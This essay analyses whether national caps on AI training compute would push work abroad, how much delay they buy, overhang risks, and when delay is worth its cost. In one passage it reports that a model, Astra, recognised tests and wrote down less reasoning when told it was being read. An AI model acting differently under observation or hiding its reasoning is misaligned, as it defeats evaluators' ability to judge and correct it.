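Singapore's pause on new data centres had a slower effect. The government stopped approving them in 2019 because of their demand for land and power (about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020), and lifted the pause in 2022. In its first round of new approvals, in 2023, it allowed only about 80 megawatts. Across the strait, Johor had about 10 megawatts in 2021, according to the research firm DC Byte. By 2024 it had more than 1,000, including sites still under construction or planned.

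Johor's growth is too large to be leakage from Singapore alone. Most of it came after the pause ended, during the AI boom and after the United States restricted chip sales to China. Land and power were also cheaper in Johor. The pause probably influenced where in the region companies built, but the amount they built depended on demand from elsewhere.

In the United States, local opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2025. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks it, counted $64 billion worth of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Early in 2026, legislators in at least six states, including New York, introduced bills to pause construction.

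We can learn little about leakage from these totals because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones and don't trace where the developers went next. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a well-known plan for a large data centre. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city limits, and changed the design to use less water. A town can keep a data centre off its land, but it has little effect on the national total while other places still want the investment. ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States by the end of 2026. A statewide pause would be harder to avoid, especially in a state with unusually good power supplies.

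### What makes computing easy to move

Bitcoin miners could leave China within months because each machine works almost independently and needs only electricity and a modest internet connection. They could pack the machines into containers and restart them wherever power was cheap. AI training is harder to move because thousands of chips have to work together, which takes fast networking, cooling and a large supply of power at one site.

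Latency, the delay in sending data from one place to another, matters much more inside a training cluster than between the cluster and its owner. The chips need very fast connections because they exchange results many times during each step of training, but the engineers who run the job can be in another country. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use their overseas chips for large training runs, because of latency, but it was probably wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

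Inference also travels well for most purposes. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Johor, and light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second:

2 × 4,500 ÷ 200,000 = 0.045 seconds

Real networks are slower than this, but someone who already waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will hardly notice the extra delay. It is a bigger problem for uses such as voice conversation or controlling a machine. A ChinaTalk reader suggested that China's legal restrictions on sending its users' data abroad are a larger obstacle than the delay.

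Power and chips are the main constraints on where large clusters can go. A developer can fly chips across the world in a day, but a new site with 100 megawatts of power can take years to build and connect. In the short term, therefore, a large training run can move only to places that already have spare power and chips, as Johor did. Chips are also the easiest part for a government to withhold. The United States doesn't govern data centres in Malaysia, but its rule change affected them because they depended on Nvidia.

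So leakage from a compute cap would depend on the cap's level. A month-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs so much power that few sites could host it, whereas a run of 10^24 could move to an ordinary data centre almost anywhere. Computing would therefore move abroad more easily under a national cap of 10^24, the level in the proposed treaty, than under one of 10^26, unless the countries that make the chips also restricted where they go.

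## Whether regulation moves firms, researchers and products

The growth of Johor shows that computing can move abroad. Premise 8 predicts that firms and researchers will move too, and companies that oppose a rule often warn that it will drive them out. Such a warning might mean that a company would move its headquarters, which sometimes involves little more than registering a new parent company abroad, or that it would move its engineers or training runs. It might also mean that investors would fund start-ups elsewhere, or that the company would stay but withhold a product from customers where the rule applies.

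How much a company gains from each of these depends on what the rule covers.

| What changes | Example | Avoids a rule on products sold in the country? | Avoids a rule on training done in the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | A French start-up sets up an American parent company | No | No |
| Research | A developer trains its next model abroad | No | Yes |
| Investment | A fund backs an American start-up instead of a German one | Only if the start-up doesn't sell there | Yes, if the start-up trains elsewhere |
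| Products | A developer doesn't release its model there | Yes | No |

Stories about firms fleeing regulation are often about headquarters, but moving a headquarters does nothing to avoid either kind of rule.

### Rules about sales and rules about work

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write in *AI regulation* that when a government restricts a technology, companies can comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the restricted activity to a laxer country while still selling to customers in the strict one. Google moved the activity in the case of Google Books, scanning the books in the United States, where it could argue that the copying was fair use. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning, and Europeans could still search the results.

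Governments can close this kind of gap by extending a law beyond their borders. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which makes American companies hand over data wherever they store it. The EU's AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world if their systems affect the EU market. A developer that moves from Paris to London but keeps its French customers still has to follow the Act.

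Companies outside the EU are paying attention to the AI Act. In a sample of almost 3,000 companies, nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their public disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Companies would have little reason to mention the Act if it didn't affect them, though mentioning it doesn't show that they comply.

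The incentives under the two kinds of rule are:

rule about work: move if cost of complying > cost of moving the work

rule about sales: withdraw if cost of complying > profit from the market

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $500 million in profit from sales in a country, where complying with a new rule would cost $20 million and moving its training abroad would cost $10 million. If the rule covers training done in the country, the developer moves the training. If it covers models sold in the country, the developer complies, because avoiding the $20 million cost would mean giving up the $500 million profit.

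Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare even for digital products, partly because companies expect governments to respond by extending their laws. They support this with examples rather than a count of cases. They also point out a possible gap in the AI Act, which requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Nobody has settled whether that law covers training done outside the EU, so developers may have a reason to train elsewhere.

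A national compute cap would most naturally apply to training done inside the country, because inspectors can only look for training runs in places their government controls. A cap would also cost a developer much more than a reporting duty does, because the developer would lose everything it expected to gain from the larger model. A developer that expected to gain $2 billion could spend almost that much to train the model in another country and still come out ahead. So even if firms rarely move to avoid paperwork, they might move to avoid a cap.

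A legislature could instead ban the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever it was trained. Developers who wanted access to a large market would then have little reason to move. But they could train the model abroad and use it themselves or sell it elsewhere, so the dangerous model would still exist. A legislature could also bind its country's own companies wherever they train, as the CLOUD Act does for data. Unlike the other two versions of the cap, that would give companies a reason to move their headquarters.

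### Models that reached Europe late

The best data on withheld products come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or never arrived, and gives the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

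The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41 models) and 7% in Britain (about 26). These counts add up to roughly the 68 cases in the data, so a model delayed or withheld in both places seems to count twice. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine others, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support.

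Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Britain kept broadly similar rules after leaving the EU, yet it had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to explain how the rules apply to language models. If so, uncertainty about the law caused some of the delays. A compute threshold should cause less of this uncertainty, though the duties that apply above it can still be vague.

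The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. This is weak reassurance, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data and the authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Markets Act (a competition law for large platforms) among the laws that technology companies most commonly blame when a service reaches Europe late. However, a company that wants a law changed has an interest in blaming it for delays. This could also affect GovAI's results, since public sources about a delay often include the company's own explanation.

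A count of delays also gives a short wait for a minor model the same weight as the permanent loss of an important one. Users in the EU rarely had to wait for the model then ranked first on Epoch AI's capability index. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late, although developers there could build applications with it from the first day. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model. Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, so the overall figures partly reflect one company's choices.

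The problem also seems to be shrinking. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain, although they offered some models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

These delays are a real drawback, and John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider them when designing AI rules. But a model's late release in Paris is not evidence that anyone moved its training. The delays support premise 7, that regulation takes away benefits, more than they support premise 8.

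### Share prices and patents

An International Monetary Fund paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), approaches the question through the stock market. It is an event study, which measures how far a company's share price moved beyond what the wider market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from market movements

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, companies that had a deeper presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher abnormal returns. The effect was stronger for companies working on uses of AI that the proposal classed as high-risk, and for those with earlier compliance experience. The researchers conclude that investors saw familiarity with EU regulation as an asset.

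If investors had expected the Act to ruin AI business in Europe, the companies most exposed to it should have done worse. But the result only compares companies with each other, and a company can gain from a law that hurts its rivals more, so it doesn't show that the Act was good for the industry as a whole. The researchers also found that companies established in the EU and expanding in AI went on to earn a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors had less of a presence in the EU. This finding is at least as consistent with the Cato Institute's complaint that regulation protects established firms as it is with a more favorable reading.

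The study also offers little evidence about compute. It relies on share prices, so it leaves out start-ups and private laboratories such as OpenAI. Investors in April 2021 could not have been reacting to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the proposal did not yet include rules for general-purpose models. The EU scrambled to add those after ChatGPT appeared, according to CSIS.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, uses 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare growth in patenting before and after major EU rules, including GDPR and the AI Act proposal. Tomić and Dragičević treat GDPR as the cleanest test of regulation alone because it had no matching subsidy programme.

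| Type of patent | Periods compared | EU growth | US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2016–20 and 2021 | 98% | 79% |
| Privacy technology | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 23% | 47% |
| Privacy technology, "high quality" only | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 71% | 44% |

EU patenting did not fall in any of these comparisons. In AI, it grew faster than American patenting but slightly slower than patenting in the rest of the world, which grew by 102%. But 2021 is the only year after the baseline that the AI result covers, and the Act was then still a proposal, three years from becoming law. The EU was also spending heavily on AI and chips at the time, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the spending from the effect of the regulation.

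They also compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier patenting had followed a similar path. AI patenting was 3.8 percentage points higher in the EU, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

Patents are a poor measure of frontier AI because a laboratory can publish a new method or keep it secret without patenting it. The privacy results have another problem, since the patents cover computer security and cryptography, which companies may buy to comply with GDPR. The law could increase demand for these products while hurting businesses that depend on personal data. The "high quality" filter is also doubtful because it keeps patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries, which selects for international collaboration as much as quality.

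Tomić and Dragičević also looked for a brain drain. In 2022, American applicants filed the equivalent of about 77 AI patents by inventors living in the EU, while EU applicants filed the equivalent of about 98 by inventors living in the United States. They conclude that talent flows towards Europe on balance. However, patents record where an inventor lives at the time, so a French engineer who has already moved to California counts as an American inventor. The comparison therefore leaves out the emigrants who would make up a brain drain.

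They estimate that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, with a range from −4% to almost 10%. They measure regulation with a general index of product-market rules, which captures little about data protection or AI. The causes they considered overlap, and their estimated shares add up to about 155%, so the 2% can't be read as a portion of the total gap. The study is fair evidence against the claim that EU regulation has caused a collapse in innovation, but a smaller effect, or one confined to a few AI laboratories, would be hard to detect in these data.

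### Why start-ups leave

Surveys of founders can show why companies move, which patents can't. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) is the most detailed recent example, although it is based on interviews and isn't a representative survey. Researchers contacted 440 companies, interviewed 91 and used 71 of the interviews. Of those 71 companies, 55 had moved to the United States and 13 to Britain.

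All 71 companies had moved only partly, and they kept their technical and research teams in the EU. Many did what founders call a flip, in which a new American company takes ownership of the original European one. Often the company then hired American sales staff, and a founder went to the US for a while to meet investors. Some of the American companies were largely shells.

The founders moved mainly for access to customers and funding. In 11 cases they said investors had explicitly asked them to move, and others moved because they expected investors to ask. Founders also often complained about regulation. They described the AI Act as a barrier to experimentation and GDPR as disproportionately burdensome, but they also objected to employment law, tax filing and having to use notaries to issue shares.

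These answers can't show how much regulation contributed, because the researchers interviewed companies that had moved but not similar ones that had stayed. If founders who stayed complain about the AI Act just as often, the complaints don't explain the moves. The companies were also founded after 2009 and had moved by 2024, the year the AI Act became law, so most of the moves probably had other causes.

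Reincorporating abroad would not help a company avoid a cap on training. The company would have to move the training itself, which it could do by renting chips abroad without relocating its engineers.

Norway is a similar case. It is outside the EU but belongs to the European single market, and its government plans to adopt the AI Act. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* names several companies that have left or said they would, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI rules. Gelato blamed taxes and chose Sweden, where the AI Act applies in full. The robotics company 1X moved to Silicon Valley and said Norwegian tax law had made it hard to hire foreign engineers. Cognite wanted faster growth than it expected in Europe's regulated market, and Consigli went to Britain looking for a business culture more open to innovation.

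Norwegian industry groups worry about the Act. Abelia, a technology business association, told Computer Weekly that early-stage companies were looking to Britain for lighter regulation and better access to capital. Bram Timmermans of the Norwegian School of Economics doubts that the Act will matter much, because most Norwegian AI companies apply the technology to established industries such as oil and fishing. OpenAI also chose Norway for a very large data centre. The country was losing headquarters while gaining computing investment, so a single figure for "AI leaving Norway" would be misleading.

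### California's predicted exodus

In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, the California bill he sponsored. OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would also have covered companies based elsewhere that offered their services to Californians. His reply is a good answer to the threat to move headquarters or staff, but not to the threat to withhold models. Withholding models would have avoided the bill, but companies would have given up customers in the most populous American state.

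Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody found out whether the companies would have carried out these threats. He signed the milder SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to The National Law Review. Besides the reporting duties, SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains.

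The companies that SB 53 covers have since expanded in California. OpenAI and Anthropic each passed one million square feet of office space in San Francisco in the spring of 2026, according to The Real Deal (2026). Allwork.Space (2026) counts 413 AI companies with offices in the city, up from 23 in 2022. California also received about 60% of all American venture capital in 2025, mostly because of AI, according to the venture capital industry's yearbook, NVCA (2026).

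These figures don't isolate the effect of SB 53. Most of the growth happened before the law took effect, and companies plan large offices well in advance. The AI boom could also hide a small effect. The number of companies is especially weak evidence, because most of the 413 must be far too small to train a model with 10^26 FLOP and so have no reason to leave because of the law. The expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic is more relevant, since the law was written for companies like them. If publishing safety plans and reporting incidents were a serious reason to leave, they would be the most likely to go.

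The office figures are decent evidence that a reporting law won't drive AI companies out of a state, but they shouldn't be applied to a cap on compute. Under a state cap, OpenAI could keep its offices in San Francisco and train its larger models in Texas, and the figures wouldn't show the move.

### GDPR and the start-ups that never appeared

Older research on GDPR measures start-ups that don't get funded and products that never launch, both of which are hard to see in moves or delays. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for technology start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to American start-ups, those in the EU made about 18% fewer deals a week and raised about 40% less per deal on average.

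Comparing the EU with the United States can exaggerate the EU's loss if some of the money moved there. Suppose each side has 100 deals, and GDPR leads investors to move five from the EU to the United States. The EU then has 95 deals and the United States 105, a gap of ten, although the EU lost only five. The study also covers only the first months after the law took effect, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce it.

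*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. It finds that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps, it estimates that the law reduces the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. That estimate is less certain than the counts because it depends on how many of the missing apps would have become popular. It also leaves out any gains in privacy.

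GDPR largely depends on where firms sell, and it covers organisations outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. Moving abroad would therefore not have exempted these apps. Their developers could avoid the law only by leaving the European market or not starting, and many seem to have done so. A rule can reduce innovation without giving firms a reason to move, so counting departures isn't enough to measure its effect on innovation.

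These findings don't carry over well to a compute threshold. GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including a single programmer with a free app, whereas a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP affects few companies. The findings are more relevant to a low cap. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop start-ups such as Arcee AI from training their larger models, and investors might not fund companies whose plans depended on exceeding it. It wouldn't affect most app developers, because they use models that others have trained.

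### Stem cells

The closest precedent for restricting an input to research is American policy on embryonic stem cells. In August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to research on existing stem-cell lines. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, and other countries kept their own policies.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared how often American and foreign scientists built on important stem-cell papers with how often they built on similar papers in fields the policy did not affect. American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery that followed.

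The policy therefore slowed research at home for a few years, until scientists found ways around it. They could stay in the country and have a partner somewhere with different rules do the restricted part of the work. The best-connected scientists were the most likely to have such a partner. AI researchers under a national cap could similarly work with a foreign group that has a large cluster. This would be easier than sharing laboratory work because training can run remotely.

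But Bush's policy withdrew only one source of money, which scientists could replace. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. A compute cap would forbid a training run above the limit no matter who paid for it, so American developers could not recover by finding another funder. The work could continue only abroad, in countries that allowed it and had the chips. The stem-cell results probably overstate how quickly domestic research would recover under a cap, and they may understate how much of it would move abroad.

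## Whether slower development makes AI safer

Even if restricted work does not move elsewhere, the case for a government limit on compute depends on two separate claims. The first is that the limit delays dangerous capabilities (premise 3). The second is that the delay lowers the risk (premise 5), which is true only if people use the time to improve safety research, security or institutions, since otherwise the world faces the same danger later.

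### How much time a limit buys

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.

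Starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerous AI by only an estimated two to three days because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can spend the six weeks looking for better methods and training existing models further, then use what they learn in the January run. That run should produce a better model than a November run would have, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the delay to dangerous AI is slightly longer than two to three days.

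Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's postponement of a training run because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The blog still accepts that some date moved, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a run by more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

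Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Gould and Bostock (2026), a 60-day waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, by only 126 days.

| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Delay |
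|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
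| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A two-week wait has more effect than a six-week postponement because the wait applies to every new model and slows the use of AI to build better AI. The effect is modest, though, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates agree fairly well, but they all come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock observe that his proposed waiting period would not add that much time.

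A limit on the whole industry's training runs could buy more. On the central estimates of Ho and colleagues, the leading models gain about 0.55 points of capability a year, of which about 0.297 comes from better methods. If every developer stopped increasing the size of its runs for two years, and methods kept improving at the same rate, the delay would be:

2 − (2 × 0.297 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 0.9 years

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stricter limit. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, so this would be roughly a tenfold cut. The AI Futures Project thinks such a policy could provide at most about a year of extra time if only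 the United States adopted it, because rivals would catch up, but years or even decades under an international agreement.

### Using the time

How long a delay would need to be depends on the plan for using it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, puts most hope in having AI do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. A few years could make a large difference to that work, but a limit would have to leave it enough compute and sufficiently capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would instead use the time to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. If better algorithms made a fixed cap ineffective within two years, the cap might help the first plan but would be almost useless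 for the second.

A government could also require companies to spend some of the time gained by slower development on safety. But much research improves both safety and capability, so an inspector may be unable to tell which a company is pursuing. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish most of the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models.

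Companies have not always used pauses well. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. The model recognised about half the tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The pause may have improved security, but the testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September 2026 that companies needed to use such time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

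A short delay probably helps security most. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can reliably get the weights back. Anthropic's postponement gives it six more weeks to strengthen its security before the next model exists. This helps whether dangerous capabilities arrive three days or thirty days later.

The timing of the delay also matters. A limit that always leaves the same share of compute for research causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project considers this a flaw, because the risk is greater later, and more capable models could also do more of the safety research. But nobody knows when the critical period will start. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pausing too early would freeze development at a point where safety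 work achieves little, and would stop people from learning when the critical period is. IFP, a think tank, would require companies to move resources out of automated AI research only if that research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

### The overhang argument

Premise 9 of the case against limits includes the claim that a limit could make things worse when it ends. The argument has four steps:

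1. A cap stops developers from training larger models.
2. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods.
3. The cap ends suddenly, because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government fears that a rival is getting ahead.
4. Developers use everything they have accumulated at once, and capability jumps before safety researchers or governments can adapt.

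*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a cap on compute would lead to a jump in AI capabilities only under two conditions. The cap has to end suddenly or fail, and developers have to be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, the cap causes a lasting delay and no jump. AI Impacts expects something between these two outcomes.

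The size of the jump can be estimated roughly. Suppose a cap freezes the size of training runs for three years while each company's stock of chips grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. By the end, the company has about 10.6 times as much computing power. If it devotes the same share of its chips to training as before, the gain on the capability scale used above is:

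0.168 × ln(10.6) ≈ 0.40 points

That jump equals about nine months of ordinary progress. By the earlier formula, the three-year freeze would have delayed capability by about 17 months, so the jump would undo roughly half the delay. The jump would be larger if the company devoted more of its chips to the run.

Better methods would add less to the jump than step 2 suggests. Developers can use most of them in runs below the cap, so capability would rise gradually while the cap was in force. The exceptions are methods that help mainly in large runs, as the Transformer did. A LessWrong forum commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* adds that a shortage of compute could push researchers to find efficient methods they would otherwise have missed. If those methods also worked at scale, capability could end up higher than without the cap.

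A cap on chip production, by contrast, stops the stock of chips from growing. When it ended, developers would have to wait for factories to make more chips and for builders to finish the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time from starting a project to releasing the product. Even so, factories can be a kind of overhang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold. A limit on AI chips alone would leave much of that manufacturing capacity in place.

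Supporters of caps give two reasons why developers would be less likely to catch up fully after a cap is lifted. AI Impacts points out that developers learn from each large training run, so a company that has skipped several sizes would probably use its chips badly at first. A cap would also reduce the revenue, investment and staff that progress brings in.

The most practical reply is to raise the cap gradually. If a regulator tripled it every six months, a tenfold increase would take about a year, and the regulator could stop if tests found a problem. Gradual increases would not help if the cap collapsed, which is why the AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder". Its plan for an international agreement includes mutually assured compute destruction, in which countries could destroy each other's chips if the agreement broke down. That might prevent a jump, but it would also create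 a new source of conflict.

Even a complete catch-up would only raise capability to the level it would have reached without the cap, unless the cap had also produced better methods. The harm comes from how fast capability rises. Whether a sudden jump after two quiet years is worse than two years of steady progress depends on how much people prepare during the quiet years.

### The closing window

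The overhang argument is a reason to be careful about imposing a cap. But Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments that wait may lose the ability to impose one. He lists 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms; the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
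| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread beyond tracking; training spread across many small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |

The most important change comes once a dangerous model exists, when controls have to shift from training to use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors who could previously concentrate on large clusters would have to monitor small ones as well. Deleting the model would not solve this, because training leaves many copies on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

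Barnett also argues that governments cannot wait for a clear warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before training a model, what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends steps that are fairly cheap now, such as tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, and encouraging small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips, none of which limits AI development.

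This is a strong argument for preparing to impose a cap, but a weaker one for imposing it immediately. A government can prepare without deciding when, or whether, to impose a cap. Some of the obstacles could also shrink with time. Carlsmith expects political support for limits to grow if the dangers become more visible, and AI might help with monitoring. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive restrictions should start today, but they all favour trying out moderate ones.

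### When a delay is worth it

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. The basic rule is that a delay is worthwhile if:

fall in probability of catastrophe × value at stake > years of delay × yearly benefit forgone

As a simple example, the harm from a catastrophe and the benefit of advanced AI can both be measured in lives. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and advanced AI would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year.

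| | Short delay, fast safety progress | Long delay, slow safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | 2 years | 10 years |
| Fall in probability of catastrophe | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected lives saved by waiting | 400 million | 80 million |
| Lives lost by waiting | 60 million | 300 million |
| Worthwhile? | Yes | No |

With these inputs, the probability of catastrophe has to fall by at least 0.375 percentage points per year of delay for the delay to be worthwhile. This threshold doesn't depend on the current level of risk, so a delay can be pointless even when the danger is enormous if waiting does nothing to reduce it, and can be worthwhile when the danger is moderate but falling quickly.

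Carlsmith does a similar calculation for superintelligence. If it ended all deaths, 0.75% of people would die for each year it was delayed. If it also removed every other threat to humanity's survival, each year of delay would leave civilisation exposed to those threats, whose combined risk he puts at about 0.1% a year. To justify delay, the risk from AI would therefore have to fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on which loss matters more. He thinks safety research could achieve this for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. He also criticises supporters of limits who would keep waiting for proof of safety even when the remaining risk is very small.

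The AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, that is a ten-year delay. On Carlsmith's figures, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 7.5 percentage points to offset the deaths of people now alive, but by only one point to offset the other threats to humanity's survival. In an example from the AI Futures Project, regulation lowers the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to 40% without the United States losing its lead. These numbers are illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, a short delay would reduce the risk by far more than it needs to.

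### People alive now and people not yet born

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when:

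(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Once waiting is an option, the question is how quickly the danger falls. Leaving out smaller terms, people should keep waiting as long as:

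yearly fall in AI risk > yearly loss from waiting × probability that a launch would succeed

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. The best length of delay then depends on what counts as a loss from waiting.

| What waiting costs | Yearly loss | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | about 3 years | 10% |
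| Deaths of people now alive, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | about 8 years | 3% |
| Other threats to humanity's survival | 0.1% | about 17 years | 0.4% |

Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years, while Carlsmith uses the share of people who actually die each year. Carlsmith's figure is better for a short delay, because many of the deaths in Bostrom's average are of people who are young now and would die decades later. The 17-year result holds only if safety research keeps progressing at the same rate throughout. Bostrom expects progress to slow after the easier problems are solved. If progress stopped after five years, there would be no reason under the rule to wait longer, even for the sake of future people.

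People alive today would prefer different launch dates, since the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch and the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. Bostrom also allows for people who value their tenth century of life less than their next ten years. They should be more cautious, for the same reason that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years.

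The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied the related question of how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. A society that is already rich gains little from more income, so it should not risk much for growth alone. But if AI also makes people live longer, the society should accept far more risk, because it is then risking lives to lengthen lives as well as to raise income.

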